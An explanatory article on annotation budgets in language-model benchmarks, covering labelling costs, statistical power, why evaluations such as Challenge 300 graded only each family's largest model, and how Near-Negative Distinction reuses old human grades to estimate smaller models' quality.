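# Annotation budgets in benchmark construction: why evaluations often label only the largest model in each family and what that leaves unknown

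## What human labels cost and how an evaluation divides them

An evaluation of language models gives several models the same items, which may be questions, documents or prompts, and scores what the models write. A computer can score items that have one right answer, such as multiple-choice questions. But a summary, a translation or a paragraph of medical advice can be worded acceptably in many ways, and a fluent one may still contain a false statement, so a person has to read it. A human label is one person's judgment of one output. An evaluation's annotation budget is the money or labour available for human labels. Because this budget is limited, evaluators must decide which models to spend it on. They can save by grading only one model from each developer's range, often the largest.

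Researchers have tried for decades to avoid having people read the outputs. The best-known automatic metrics, BLEU and ROUGE, count the word sequences that an output shares with a reference text written by a person. In *Repairing the Cracked Foundation*, Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam (2022) reviewed twenty years of evidence on such metrics and concluded that they reward surface similarity at the expense of meaning and become less reliable as tasks become more open-ended. In one example from their survey, a summary turns a "former London mayoral candidate" into a "former London mayor", which is false even though nearly every word matches. Newer evaluations often use another language model as an automatic judge, which is cheap but makes its own errors.

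A model family is a set of models from one developer that share a design and a training recipe and differ mainly in size, meaning the number of parameters, the values adjusted during training. Meta's Llama 3.1, for example, comes in versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and each version's name includes its parameter count. Many developers no longer publish these counts. *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses* (2026) lists Llama models with their parameter counts, but it also lists Amazon's Nova micro, lite and pro and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, for which outsiders know only the order of the product tiers. For these families, "the largest model" means the top tier, which is usually the most expensive. Outsiders can reasonably guess, but don't know, that it also has the most parameters.

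### The bill

The labelling cost of an evaluation is a product of four numbers:

cost = models × items × raters per item × price per label

"Raters per item" means the number of people who grade each model's output on that item. For *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), participants put 62 questions to 10 models and rated all 620 answers on a five-point scale. That took each participant about 60 hours, or just under six minutes an answer. An eleventh model would have added 62 answers and about six hours per participant.

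The price of human annotation varies widely. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) estimates that a human preference label costs $1.30 to $1.55 in annotators' labour alone, based on dividing the cost of an older dataset by its 39,000 to 45,000 samples. (A synthetic equivalent, which a language model both writes and labels, costs one or two cents.) *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) assumes a cost of 5 cents to $1 per item. Careful checking of longer text costs far more. Gehrmann and colleagues cite a protocol for finding factual errors in which one 300-word text took an annotator 20 to 30 minutes and cost about $30. At that rate, 600 texts from one model cost $18,000, and 600 from each of three sizes in a family cost $54,000. Experts who graded outputs for *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional work tasks, took over an hour on average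 per comparison.

The price of a label also varies within one evaluation. Evaluators pay mostly for annotators' time, and *How to Select Datapoints for Efficient Human Evaluation of NLG Models?* (2025) reports that translation items on which models did badly also tended to take people longer to grade, though the correlation was a modest 0.33. An evaluator who grades only the hardest items to save money may therefore save less than the reduction in item count suggests.

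The cost factor most relevant to model families is the number of models, but it applies only to some evaluations. When people mark social media comments as toxic or harmless, they label the comments themselves, so the same labels can be used to test any number of models. In evaluations of free-form text, each model writes its own answers, and somebody has to read each one.

Comparing models with each other takes even more labels. Many evaluations show a rater two outputs and ask which is better, because people find that easier than giving a grade. With M models there are M(M − 1)/2 possible pairs, which grows with the square of M, so 5 models give 10 pairs and 15 models give 105. Evaluators can avoid this growth by comparing every model with one common opponent, as GDPval's headline results do with a human professional's work, but then raters never compare two models directly.

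### One budget, two designs

Suppose five developers each sell three sizes of model, and an evaluator can pay for 6,000 labels. With two raters per output, those labels cover 3,000 outputs. The evaluator can grade one model per family on 600 items each, or all fifteen models on 200 items each.

The difference between these designs shows up in the standard error, the typical distance between a score measured on a sample of items and the score on all such items. For a share of correct answers p measured on N items, the standard error is the square root of p(1 − p)/N. If a model's true score is 70%, that comes to 1.9 percentage points with 600 items and 3.2 points with 200. (The calculation treats the two raters as settling on one verdict per output. A second rater makes the verdict sturdier but adds no new item.)

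Statistical power is the probability that an experiment will detect a real difference. Researchers usually aim for at least 80%. The table also shows what that standard implies here, assuming scores near 70%, the usual 5% significance threshold and no tendency for two models to fail on the same items.

| | One model per family (5) | Every size (15) |
|---|---|---|
| Items per model | 600 | 200 |
| Standard error of one score | 1.9 points | 3.2 points |
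| Standard error of the difference between two models | 2.6 points | 4.6 points |
| Smallest difference with 80% power | about 7 points | about 13 points |

In practice, models tend to fail on the same items, which reduces the standard error of the difference between their scores. If two equally good models get the same verdict on 80% of items, that standard error falls to about 1.8 points in the smaller design and 3.2 in the larger one.

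So tripling the number of models multiplies the error by the square root of three, roughly 1.7. This makes the ranking of the five top models less precise. The fifteen-model design may still be better for learning about size, since one size per family cannot show a scaling trend however precise the scores are. Averaged over the five families, the gap between the largest and smallest model would also have a standard error of only about 2 points, provided the families' errors were roughly independent.

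If the evaluator uses pairwise grading and divides the 6,000 labels evenly among all pairs of models, each pair gets 600 judgments when there are five models, but only about 57 when there are fifteen.

### More items or more raters

The evaluator in the example could also drop the second rater. They could then label 400 items for each of the fifteen models, with a standard error of 2.3 points, close to the 1.9 of the five-model design. But without a second rater, one person's mistake would directly affect the score, and the evaluator couldn't measure how often two raters would disagree.

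How much that matters depends on what the evaluation measures. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, studied the trade-off by simulation. They fitted statistical distributions to five sets of human labels on toxic comments, chatbot safety, offensive language and job-related tweets. They then used these distributions to generate artificial labels for two simulated models, one designed to be worse. They varied the total number of labels from 100 to 50,000 and the raters per item from 1 to 500, and checked how reliably a significance test detected the difference between the models.

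Two of the team, Korn and Welty (2026), presented the work for a wider audience at Google Research in *Building better AI benchmarks*. They say that the customary one to five raters per item are often too few, that reliable results often need more than ten, and that about 1,000 labels can suffice if the evaluator splits them well between items and raters. The advice to use more than ten raters applies to metrics that compare a model with the whole spread of human opinion. For plain accuracy, which grades each answer as correct or incorrect by whether it matches the most common human label, Pandita and colleagues found the opposite: in four of the five datasets, the smallest sufficient budget used one or two raters per item. The exception had twelve answer categories. In one set of simulations with 2,500 labels, the better model scored higher on accuracy 86% of the time with one rater on each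 of 2,500 items, but only 41% of the time with 100 raters on each of 25 items.

The team did not test these simulations on newly collected labels, which it says were beyond its lab's budget. The thresholds also depend on the method. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), the budget that accuracy and several other metrics needed for a significant result rose from 500 labels to 2,500 when the simulation drew its samples differently. The preference for items over raters does have some theoretical support. According to *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), Dorner and Hardt showed that, under particular assumptions about comparisons with two outcomes, labelling new items can be better than relabelling old ones if the budget is large enough. None of this work varies the number of models. Its labels belong to items and can be used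 for every model, so applying its findings to free-form text, where every output needs its own labels, requires extrapolation. That seems safe for factual grading with clear instructions, but much less so for matters of taste.

### What evaluators actually do

Human evaluations have long used small samples. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) covers 117 comparisons from 41 papers at EMNLP 2019, a large conference on language technology. In each comparison, people had rated a new model against the best existing one. Raters saw 100 items or fewer in 69% of these experiments and more than 200 in only 18%. The most common design collected three ratings per item.

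To find out what such a design can detect, they estimated from several large datasets how much ratings vary between items and between raters, then simulated thousands of experiments with a known difference built in. Power is the share of these experiments that detected the difference. At the level of variation typical of most of their datasets, three raters and 100 items gave too little power unless the true difference was at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even with less variation, detecting a difference of 0.05 required ten or more ratings on each of 100 items. Low power also tends to inflate published differences, because a small experiment that reaches significance has probably drawn a sample in which the difference happened to be larger than the true one.

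Six years later the numbers had changed only a little. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) examined papers from the main computational linguistics conferences of 2023 to 2025 that generate long-form text and have people evaluate it. They narrowed 9,172 papers to 1,891 with the help of language models, then read a sample and coded 284 papers by hand against a list of 37 questions. Among papers that gave the figures, the median sample was 170, with a range of 10 to 23,040, and the median number of annotators was three. No paper used a power analysis to choose its sample size, and 9% reported a standard error, a confidence interval or anything similar for the human ratings. Only 29% mentioned payment, so an outsider cannot work out what most of these evaluations cost.

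If all 170 samples came from one model with a true score of 70%, the standard error would be 3.5 points, slightly larger than in the fifteen-model design above. Where a paper split its 170 samples among several models, each score is even less precise. The typical evaluation grades few models but still doesn't achieve high precision, because it collects few labels in total.

Human grading is also losing ground relative to the work that might need it. Between 2023 and 2025 the share of papers on long-form generation went from about 30% to 50%, while the share that both studied it and used human evaluation stayed near 20%. Half of the hand-coded papers used automatic judges as well. (The conference-wide shares rest on the language models' sorting, and 72 of the 356 papers that the team sampled for hand-coding turned out not to belong, so the exact levels deserve some suspicion.)

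For pairwise preferences, *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) defines the preference margin δ as the distance between 50% and the share of raters who prefer one model. As a rule of thumb, detecting a margin with 90% power takes about 2.63/δ² judgments, excluding ties. If 60% of raters prefer the better model, δ is 0.10 and the evaluation needs 263 judgments. At 55%, the margin is half as large and the number of judgments quadruples to about 1,050. By the same rule, the 600 judgments per pair in the five-model design could reliably detect a 57% preference, while the 57 judgments per pair in the fifteen-model design could reliably detect only preferences of about 71% or more.

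Real comparisons often fall below such thresholds. Lee examined pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes on Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between two models' answers. In 6 of the 34 pairs (17.6%), the margin was 0.10 or less, and detecting the median margin in that group would take about 500 judgments. The percentage is uncertain because the sample is small, but this doesn't affect the calculation of how many judgments are needed or Lee's main warning that an inconclusive result from a small evaluation is not evidence that two models are equally good.

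Lee proves that when the difference between two models is spread thinly across all kinds of prompts, no way of allocating judgments does substantially better than sampling prompts in proportion. Lee also argues that a curated set of prompts such as MT-Bench makes differences easier to see, and reports that preferences varied less from prompt to prompt on MT-Bench (a variance of 0.066) than on Arena (0.102). But the margins don't clearly support this. The median margin was 0.285 on MT-Bench and 0.321 on Arena, and the near-ties on MT-Bench would have needed almost 1,900 judgments. Lee suggests first estimating the margin with a pilot of 30 to 100 judgments. In the worked example, 50 judgments give a 56% preference, which implies a full study of 731 judgments. However, a sample of 50 has a standard error of 7 points, which is larger than the 6-point margin being measured, so a pilot of this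 size can identify a hopeless comparison but can't reliably set a budget.

### Why the largest model gets the labels

These surveys don't show how often evaluators grade only the top model of each family. Mei and colleagues' 37 questions cover raters, pay, instructions and statistics, but not which models people graded. The usual explanations for the choice are therefore mostly inferences about motive, some better supported than others.

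The most obvious reason to label only the largest model is that evaluators expect it to be the best. *Evaluating LLMs for Answering Student Questions in Introductory Programming Courses* (2026) compared models within several families on 170 student questions, and the flagships consistently scored higher. The gains shrank towards the top, and even the cheapest models did very well. This result supports the expectation, but it comes from one task and doesn't show that anybody chose models because of it.

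A second likely motive for labelling only the largest model is to report a headline result. A developer who wants to claim the best translation system, or a benchmark author who wants to report how good the technology has become, needs a score for the strongest model, and labels on smaller models don't contribute to that score. Gehrmann and colleagues distinguish selecting the best model from characterising how good a model is, and find that evaluation practice concentrates on selection, which suggests but does not quite show that evaluators label the largest model for this reason.

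The third explanation is that the largest models' errors are the hardest to catch automatically, so human grading is most useful there. This is the weakest of the three reasons to grade the largest model alone, though part of it is well founded. Gehrmann and colleagues note that strong models differ from each other less often and more subtly, and cite a calculation by Wei and Jia that detecting a one-point difference on a 100-point translation scale would take 10,000 perfect judgments. They also cite work by Peyrard in which metrics with a good record gave conflicting results for high-quality summaries. But a later study by Bhandari and colleagues, also in their survey, found the same conflict wherever the summaries were close in quality, good or bad. If metrics fail because outputs are close in quality, comparing two neighbouring sizes in one family might require human graders as much as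 comparing two rival flagships does.

When authors explain why they chose their models, the reasons look different. *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) covers models that write code comments, all with 7 to 8 billion parameters. That was the largest size that all the families under study had in common, and matching sizes kept differences in scale from confounding the comparison between families. This is a documented reason for grading one size per family, but that size need not be any family's largest.

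Price can even keep the largest models out of parts of an evaluation. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, the top models in their families, on only one of its nine tasks because of their cost. On that task, Fable narrowly beat Astra, and both finished behind Gemini 3.5 Flash, a much cheaper model from Google.

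## Challenge 300: only the largest model of each family graded

Challenge 300 is a set of 300 questions for models that answer in free text. Oyvind Tafjord and Peter Clark of the Allen Institute for AI introduced it in 2021 in *General-Purpose Question-Answering with Macaw*, which also presented their model, Macaw. They compared Macaw with models from three other families and scored the answers by hand, but only for the largest model in each family.

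The questions came from the researchers' attempts to "break" Macaw, as VentureBeat (2022) put it. One of them is "Can you sit and stand at the same time?" A computer would struggle to mark answers to questions like these. When somebody asked Macaw how to make a house conduct electricity, it suggested metal paint, which is a reasonable answer that few answer keys would contain. So the graders read each answer and gave it 1 for correct, 0.5 for partially correct or 0 for incorrect. These were the resulting scores, as percentages:

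| Model | Developer | Parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macaw 11B | AI2 | 11 billion | 75.0 |
| GPT-3 davinci | OpenAI | 175 billion | 64.9 |
| Jurassic-1 jumbo | AI21 Labs | 178 billion | 64.9 |
| T5-CBQA XXL | Google | 11 billion | 57.3 |

Macaw and T5-CBQA are versions of T5, an earlier Google model. Google trained T5-CBQA to answer factual questions from memory, while AI2 trained Macaw on roughly 300,000 questions and answers from existing datasets.

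AI2's *2022 01 newsletter* (2022) stressed that Macaw beat GPT-3 despite being "an order of magnitude smaller". That claim is fair for these two models, and it shows that the right training can more than make up for a sixteenfold difference in size on questions like these. But it doesn't show how much size matters when the training stays the same.

### The sizes without grades

Macaw comes in three sizes, with 11 billion, 3 billion and 770 million parameters. Tafjord and Clark compared all three on another test, the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), a set of multiple-choice science questions. On its harder part, ARC Challenge, the three sizes scored 76.9, 69.6 and 53.9, a drop of 23 points from largest to smallest.

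The number of questions doesn't explain why one test covered three sizes and the other only one. According to *Think you have Solved Question Answering?* (2018), which introduced ARC, the development set of ARC Challenge has 299 questions, almost the same number as Challenge 300. The difference is in the scoring. An extra model costs only some computing time on ARC, but on Challenge 300 somebody has to read 300 more answers. Laban, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Near-Negative Distinction*, called the decision to grade only the largest models understandable for this reason, but pointed out that it limits what anyone can learn about the effect of size. (They later estimated the missing results by reusing the existing grades.)

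Tafjord and Clark collected answers from the smaller Macaw models but did not grade them. The README for Macaw's code, which Ecosyste.ms' *Macaw* page reproduces, links to Challenge 300 answers from Macaw "at different sizes".

For readers who want a sense of how much worse the smaller models are, the README gives ARC scores instead. They are a poor substitute, because the drop depends heavily on the test. When the models could also see passages retrieved from a collection of science texts, the smallest Macaw scored 19.7 points below the largest on ARC Challenge, but only 8.7 points below it on ARC Easy. Without those passages the gaps were 24.1 and 21.0 points. (The README's scores for the two smaller models on ARC Challenge, 68.2 and 57.2, differ slightly from the paper's, which is why the first gap is 19.7 points rather than 23.)

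The format could also make the drop larger on Challenge 300 than on ARC. Most ARC questions have four options, so a model that knew nothing would still get about a quarter of them right, but it would score almost nothing on Challenge 300. The drop could instead be smaller if the smaller models kept more of their common sense than of their science knowledge, and the ARC scores aren't enough to tell which is the case.

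### Why one size per family cannot show a scaling trend

A simple model of the scores separates the effect of size from everything else about a family:

score = family effect + slope × log₁₀(size / 11 billion)

The family effect is the score a family would get at 11 billion parameters. It reflects the training data, the training method and anything else the models in a family share. The slope is the number of points a model gains when its size grows tenfold. For simplicity, we assume all families have the same slope.

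The four scores from Challenge 300 give four equations, but there are five unknowns, the four family effects and the slope. For any slope, some set of family effects reproduces the four scores exactly. The table shows this for four very different slopes, treating both large models as having 175 billion parameters.

| Assumed slope, in points per tenfold increase | Macaw at 11 billion | T5-CBQA at 11 billion | GPT-3 and Jurassic-1 at 11 billion |
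|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 75.0 | 57.3 | 76.9 |
| 0 | 75.0 | 57.3 | 64.9 |
| +10 | 75.0 | 57.3 | 52.9 |
| +20 | 75.0 | 57.3 | 40.9 |

Every row fits the published results perfectly. In the first row, larger models do worse, and a GPT-3 model of Macaw's size would score slightly higher than Macaw. In the last row, larger models do much better, and the same GPT-3 model would score 34 points lower than Macaw.

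The evaluator needs to grade a second model size from at least one family. If families have different slopes, as seems likely, each family needs its own second size. Adding more questions would only make the same four scores more precise, and adding a fifth family with one graded model would add one new unknown along with one equation.

One could try to get around this by assuming that family effects are unrelated to size and comparing averages. The two models with 11 billion parameters average 66.2, and the two near 175 billion average 64.9. Taken at face value, each tenfold increase in size lowers the score by about one point.

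But the two smaller models differ by 17.7 points, although they are the same size and both started from T5. Sampling error explains little of that gap, which has a standard error of about 4 points, so most of it must come from training. With differences this large between families, an average over two of them depends mostly on which two the evaluator picked. The larger models would lead by 7.6 points if Macaw were left out, and trail by 10.1 if T5-CBQA were left out instead.

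With dozens of families at each size, the differences in training might average out, but only if training were unrelated to size, which is doubtful. Clark and Tafjord told VentureBeat that the additional training for the largest Macaw took 30 hours on one of Google's specialised AI processors. The same kind of training costs much more for a model sixteen times larger, so developers may specialise smaller models more often. A comparison across families would then make small models look better than their size alone would.

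### What a second size would have cost

The four published scores required 1,200 graded answers. By the cost formula in the previous section, grading the two smaller Macaws as well would have added 600, increasing the work by half. (Laban and colleagues count five graded models in the dataset, which would make the relative increase smaller.)

This is not much in absolute terms. Macaw's answers tend to be very short, and grading 300 of them at one minute each would take five hours. At the rate mentioned earlier for text annotation, 5 cents to $1 per item, it would cost $15 to $300.

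The researchers could also have graded fewer questions. Suppose that the smallest Macaw did as much worse on Challenge 300 as it did on ARC Challenge, so that it scored 52 against the largest model's 75. With 100 questions, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.75 × 0.25 / 100 + 0.52 × 0.48 / 100) ≈ 0.066

or nearly 7 points. The 23-point drop would be about three and a half times as large, and the chance of detecting it at the usual 5% threshold would be over 90%. This calculation overstates the error a little, because it treats partially correct answers as simply right or wrong and ignores the tendency of models to fail on the same questions.

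Grading 100 questions gives 80% power only for drops of about 18 points or more, so an evaluator would usually miss a gap like the 8.7 points on ARC Easy. Finding no clear difference in 100 answers therefore rules out only a large drop. With all 300 questions, the threshold falls to about 10 points.

Tafjord and Clark could have added the smallest Macaw without any extra labels by grading five models on 240 questions each. For a score near 65%, that would have raised the standard error from 2.8 points to 3.1, which seems worth it to learn something about the effect of model size.

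People who couldn't run the largest Macaw had no way of knowing whether the smaller versions also beat GPT-3 on Challenge 300. The largest version needs about 48 gigabytes of graphics memory. One way to get that much in early 2022 was to buy two of Nvidia's 24-gigabyte cards, which VentureBeat priced at $3,000 or more. If scores dropped as much from the largest model to the smaller ones on Challenge 300 as they did on ARC Challenge, the 3-billion-parameter version would have scored about 68, slightly ahead of GPT-3, and the smallest about 52, far behind it.

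### Where to put the labels

An evaluator who can afford only some of the sizes has to choose which ones to grade. Experimenters in other fields face the same choice when they decide which doses of a drug or which prices to test. List, Sadoff and Wagner (2011), in *So you want to run an experiment, now what?*, collected the standard results for economists. If the relationship is a straight line, the variance of the estimated slope is

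variance of one observation / (number of observations × variance of the dose)

Here the "dose" is the logarithm of model size, and an observation is one graded answer. The evaluator can estimate the slope more precisely by grading more answers or by spreading the sizes further apart, and tripling the variance of the dose helps as much as tripling the number of answers. For a fixed number of answers, that variance is greatest when half come from the smallest model and half from the largest. An answer from a model in the middle adds almost nothing to the estimate, because a steep line and a shallow one can pass through the same middle point.

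The next table applies this to the Macaw family with 300 labels in total, assuming scores average about 67% and answers are independent. The slope is again the gain in points per tenfold increase in size. The bend is the difference between the middle model's score and the average of the other two. It would be almost zero if scores followed a straight line on a logarithmic scale of size, because 3 billion parameters is almost halfway between 770 million and 11 billion on that scale.

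| Labels for 770M / 3B / 11B | Standard error of the slope | Standard error of the bend |
|---|---|---|
| 0 / 0 / 300 | cannot estimate | cannot estimate |
| 0 / 150 / 150 | 9.6 | cannot estimate |
| 150 / 0 / 150 | 4.7 | cannot estimate |
| 100 / 100 / 100 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| 75 / 150 / 75 | 6.6 | 5.4 |

Tafjord and Clark made the choice in the first row. The second row shows that grading the largest model and the next size down gives a slope only half as precise as grading the largest and smallest. An evaluator who has already graded the largest model should therefore usually grade the smallest next.

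List and colleagues add that right-or-wrong outcomes vary most when the score is near 50%, so a model with a score closer to 50% should get more of the labels. With expected scores of 75% and 52%, though, the best split is about 46 to 54, so the adjustment is hardly worth making.

The two-ended design can't detect a bend in the trend, because any two points lie on a straight line. If quality rises steeply up to 3 billion parameters and then levels off, or peaks in the middle, the scores at the two ends look the same as they would under steady improvement. Adding a middle size makes a bend detectable. To measure the bend as precisely as possible, List and colleagues recommend giving half of the observations to the middle and a quarter to each end, as in the last row of the table. If the trend is straight, this design's standard error for the slope is about 41% higher than that of the two-ended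 design.

Gelman (2008) asked whether what an experimenter learns about a bend is worth this loss of precision. For an evaluation the size of Challenge 300, it often won't be. On ARC Challenge, a straight line between the scores of the smallest and largest Macaw models predicts 65.7 for the middle model, which actually scored 69.6, so the gains do seem to slow down as the model grows. But with 299 questions per model, the standard error of this 3.9-point bend is about 3.3 points, and with the README's scores the bend shrinks to less than one point. Detecting a 4-point bend with 80% power would take around 1,600 questions for each model size, or somewhat fewer if the models tend to fail on the same questions.

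The middle model may still be worth grading for another reason, which is that someone who wants to use the 3-billion-parameter Macaw cares about that model's own score, whatever the shape of the curve. Grading only the smallest and largest models is the best way to learn whether size matters at all, but that person can then only guess the middle score by assuming it falls on a straight line between the other two.

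### Limits of the test itself

Even for the four graded models, 300 questions leave considerable uncertainty. Macaw's lead of 10.1 points over GPT-3 has a standard error of about 3.7, which puts the true lead between 3 and 17 points. GPT-3 and Jurassic-1 got identical scores, but one could actually be up to 7 points better. Laban and colleagues note that the questions fall into 20 categories, an average of 15 questions each, so results for any single category are very imprecise.

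Tafjord and Clark also graded the answers themselves, including those of their own model, and partial credit left them some discretion. But a few generous decisions could not have produced Macaw's lead of about 30 points. They would have had to be half a point too generous to Macaw, or too harsh to GPT-3, about 60 times. Grading bias would have affected a comparison of Macaw's three sizes less, because the researchers had little reason to favour one of their own models over another, and equal leniency towards all three would shift every score in the same direction.

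The origin of the questions is harder to correct for, because it could bias the comparison in either direction. The questions were meant to break Macaw, which should put it at a disadvantage against the other models and make its lead more impressive. But Macaw scored 75%, so most of the questions failed to break it, and the researchers may have kept returning to the kinds of question their model was built to handle.

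The same problem would affect a comparison of sizes. If the researchers aimed their questions at the weaknesses of the largest Macaw, some of its failures will be due to wording that a smaller version happens to handle. This is plausible, because VentureBeat reported that Macaw could fail when someone rephrased a question. Such failures would lower the largest model's score more than the smaller ones' and make the effect of size look weaker than it is. An evaluator could measure that effect better by writing the questions without testing them on any of the models, or by writing equal numbers aimed at the weaknesses of each size.

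## Near-Negative Distinction: old labels reused to test the ungraded sizes

Laban and colleagues studied the smaller Macaw models by reusing existing grades instead of collecting new ones. Their method, Near-Negative Distinction (NND), works because a language model can assign a probability to any text, including another model's answer. An evaluator takes two existing answers to the same question, one that people marked good and one they marked bad, and checks which one the model being tested assigns a higher probability.

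### How a test works

The method needs an evaluation in which people graded several outputs for the same item, with grades that clearly rank some outputs above others. The evaluator then does the following:

1. Group the graded answers by question.
2. Sort each group into good and bad answers.
3. Pair every good answer with every bad answer to the same question.
4. Compute the length-normalised log-likelihood of both answers under the model being tested.
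5. Count a pass if the good answer scores higher.

Near-Negative Distinction (NND) pairs each answer that people graded good with each one they graded bad, so five graded answers, two of them good, give six pairs. The notes to Laban and colleagues' code include an example from Challenge 300, a question about how to divert an asteroid heading for the Earth. Macaw's suggestion to "launch a space shuttle into orbit around it" got no credit, while a variant called Macaw-answer-11b got full credit for a spacecraft that intercepts and deflects the asteroid. A new model might propose something else, such as a black hole, and a person would need some physics to grade that. With NND, the evaluator only compares the probabilities the new model assigns to the two old answers.

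A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives a probability to every possible next token. To score an existing answer C with tokens w₁ to w_N, the evaluator feeds it to the model and reads off the probability of each token:

LL(C) = (1/N) × Σ log P(wᵢ | question, w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)

Suppose people have graded two answers to "Would a snowball survive in a hot oven?" The probabilities in the table are invented, each word counts as one token, and punctuation is ignored.

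| Answer | Grade | Probability of each token | Product | LL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No, it would melt | good | 0.35, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.084 | −0.62 |
| Yes | bad | 0.2 | 0.2 | −1.61 |

The model passes, because −0.62 is higher than −1.61. It would fail if we didn't divide by N, because the good answer as a whole is less than half as probable as "Yes". It is less probable only because it is longer, and each extra token multiplies the product by another number below 1. Without the division, short answers would have a large advantage.

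A model's pass rate is the share of tests it passes. Choosing at random would give 50%. Evaluators can also compute the pass rate for each type of question or error.

### The trends in three families

Laban and colleagues paired the correct answers in Challenge 300 with the incorrect ones to make 829 tests, though the set they released has 807. They ran the tests on twelve models: four sizes of T5 trained on the question-answering dataset Natural Questions, five sizes of UnifiedQA (the model that AI2 developed into Macaw), and the three sizes of Macaw.

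Pass rates rose gradually with size for UnifiedQA and Macaw. For T5 they peaked at the Large version, which has about 770 million parameters, and the family trailed the other two overall. The team also merged the question categories into five groups. UnifiedQA and Macaw improved steadily with size on common sense, creativity and science, but stagnated or got worse on comprehension and on "entity" questions, such as how many coins are in a cup after somebody adds two. Laban and colleagues suggest that people who care about one kind of question might be better off with a smaller model.

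The dataset is too small to support advice that specific. Five graded answers can produce at most six pairs, so the 829 tests come from between 139 and 300 questions. If a model tends to pass or fail all the tests on a question together, the standard error of a 60% pass rate could be as high as 4 points, compared with 1.7 points for 829 independent tests. For a group with a fifth of the tests, the standard error is roughly 4 to 9 points, so a flat or slightly falling trend could easily be noise.

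### Checking pass rates against human grades

The team tested whether pass rates reflect quality by comparing them with human scores for models that people had graded. Rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree, from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. Gap correlation measures whether models that are far apart in human scores are also far apart in pass rates. For question answering, NND reached a rank correlation of 0.67 and a gap correlation of 0.86. The best results among eight automatic metrics, including BLEU and ROUGE, were 0.40 and 0.63.

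However, the figures for question answering rest on only three models. Three models form three pairs, so without ties a single rank correlation can only be −1, −1/3, 1/3 or 1. NND would average 0.67 if it ranked all three models correctly half of the time and swapped one pair the other half. A random ranking would put all three in the correct order one time in six. The team repeated the check for each question category, but always with the same three models.

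These models were probably also all the same size. The check required models with public weights, and the only ones graded on Challenge 300 are T5-CBQA, Macaw and Macaw-answer-11b, which all have 11 billion parameters. If so, the check shows that pass rates can distinguish between training methods, but it doesn't compare sizes.

Another reason to be careful with these correlations is that the tests include the graded models' own answers. According to Tafjord and Clark, Macaw by default picks the most probable token at each step, so the answer it wrote will tend to have a high probability under Macaw itself. Macaw will therefore usually pass the tests containing that answer if people marked it good and fail them if they marked it bad, although dividing by length can break this link in individual cases. A graded model's pass rate thus partly repeats its human score. This doesn't happen with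 a model that nobody graded, so the correlations probably overstate how well NND works for ungraded models, which are the ones people would want to use it on.

The same effect could distort the trends within families. With five graded models, about two in five tests contain any given model's answer. Based on the four published scores, and assuming that models fail independently, Macaw's answer would be the good one in about 64% of the tests that contain it, but T5-CBQA's in only about 38%. This would raise the largest Macaw's pass rate relative to the smaller ones and lower the largest T5's, which might partly explain why T5 seemed to peak at a smaller size. It's a weaker explanation for the 3-billion-parameter T5, which also did worse than the Large version. UnifiedQA's trend is more trustworthy because nobody graded its answers, although its largest version is closely related to the largest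 Macaw. An evaluator could settle this by rerunning each family's comparison without the tests that include an answer from that family.

### Quiz Design

Question generation provides better evidence about size. In *Quiz Design Task* (Laban, Wu and colleagues, 2022), ten current or former teachers created reading quizzes with the help of seven models. Each teacher picked a text and a concept to ask about, such as Gustave Eiffel in an article on the Statue of Liberty, then saw the models' questions in random order and accepted or rejected each one. Teachers could reject a question because it was disfluent, had a different answer from the intended one, or didn't suit the context.

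The teachers labelled 3,164 questions and received a $50 gift card each, or about 16 cents per label. Their agreement was moderate, with a correlation of 0.47 on the 665 questions that more than one of them judged. In this study, the team left the largest models ungraded because including them would have made the interface too slow.

From the labels, Laban and colleagues built 2,686 tests. They ran them on the seven original models and on three that the teachers had never graded:

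| Model | Accepted by teachers (%) | NND pass rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 distilled | 33.4 | 44.9 |
| GPT-2 base | 40.9 | 52.3 |
| GPT-2 medium | 51.3 | 60.8 |
| BART base | 52.0 | 59.6 |
| BART large | 58.4 | 64.2 |
| ProphetNet | 53.5 | 67.7 |
| MixQG large | 68.4 | 70.9 |
| MixQG 3B | not graded | 72.9 |
| Macaw 3B | not graded | 69.2 |
| Macaw 11B | not graded | 70.6 |

Within families, pass rates followed the teachers' judgments closely. From the distilled to the medium GPT-2, the share of questions teachers accepted rose by 17.9 points and the pass rate by 15.9. From BART base to BART large, the increases were 6.4 and 4.6 points. This is the strongest evidence that NND can measure the effect of size, though it comes from two families of small models, and the tests again include the models' own outputs. The distilled GPT-2 passed fewer than half of its tests, as one would expect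 if it often gave its own rejected questions a higher probability than the accepted ones.

Comparisons between families were less reliable. ProphetNet's pass rate was 3.5 points higher than BART large's, but the rate at which teachers accepted its questions was 4.9 points lower. This may be partly because ProphetNet's output is all lower case, which some teachers counted as an error and others ignored.

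Among the three new models, MixQG 3B had the highest pass rate, 2 points above the best model in the original study. Laban and colleagues describe such results as a projection of how the new models would have performed with the teachers, but the projection is rough. A straight line fitted to the seven graded models predicts that teachers would accept about 67% of MixQG 3B's questions, with a 95% prediction interval from about 55% to 79%. That interval is too wide to tell whether MixQG 3B would have beaten MixQG large.

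### Errors that the tests leave out

All the bad answers in Challenge 300 came from models with at least 11 billion parameters. If a smaller model makes mistakes that no large model made, NND has no test for them. Incoherent answers might be one example. Tafjord and Clark counted these separately and found only 52 among the 1,200 answers they scored, more than half of them from T5-CBQA. If incoherent answers become much more common as models get smaller, NND will mostly miss the increase.

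Easy questions drop out too, because when all the large models answer a question correctly, there is no bad answer to pair with a correct one. A small model might fail many of these questions without lowering its pass rate. Both gaps probably make the effect of size look smaller than it is.

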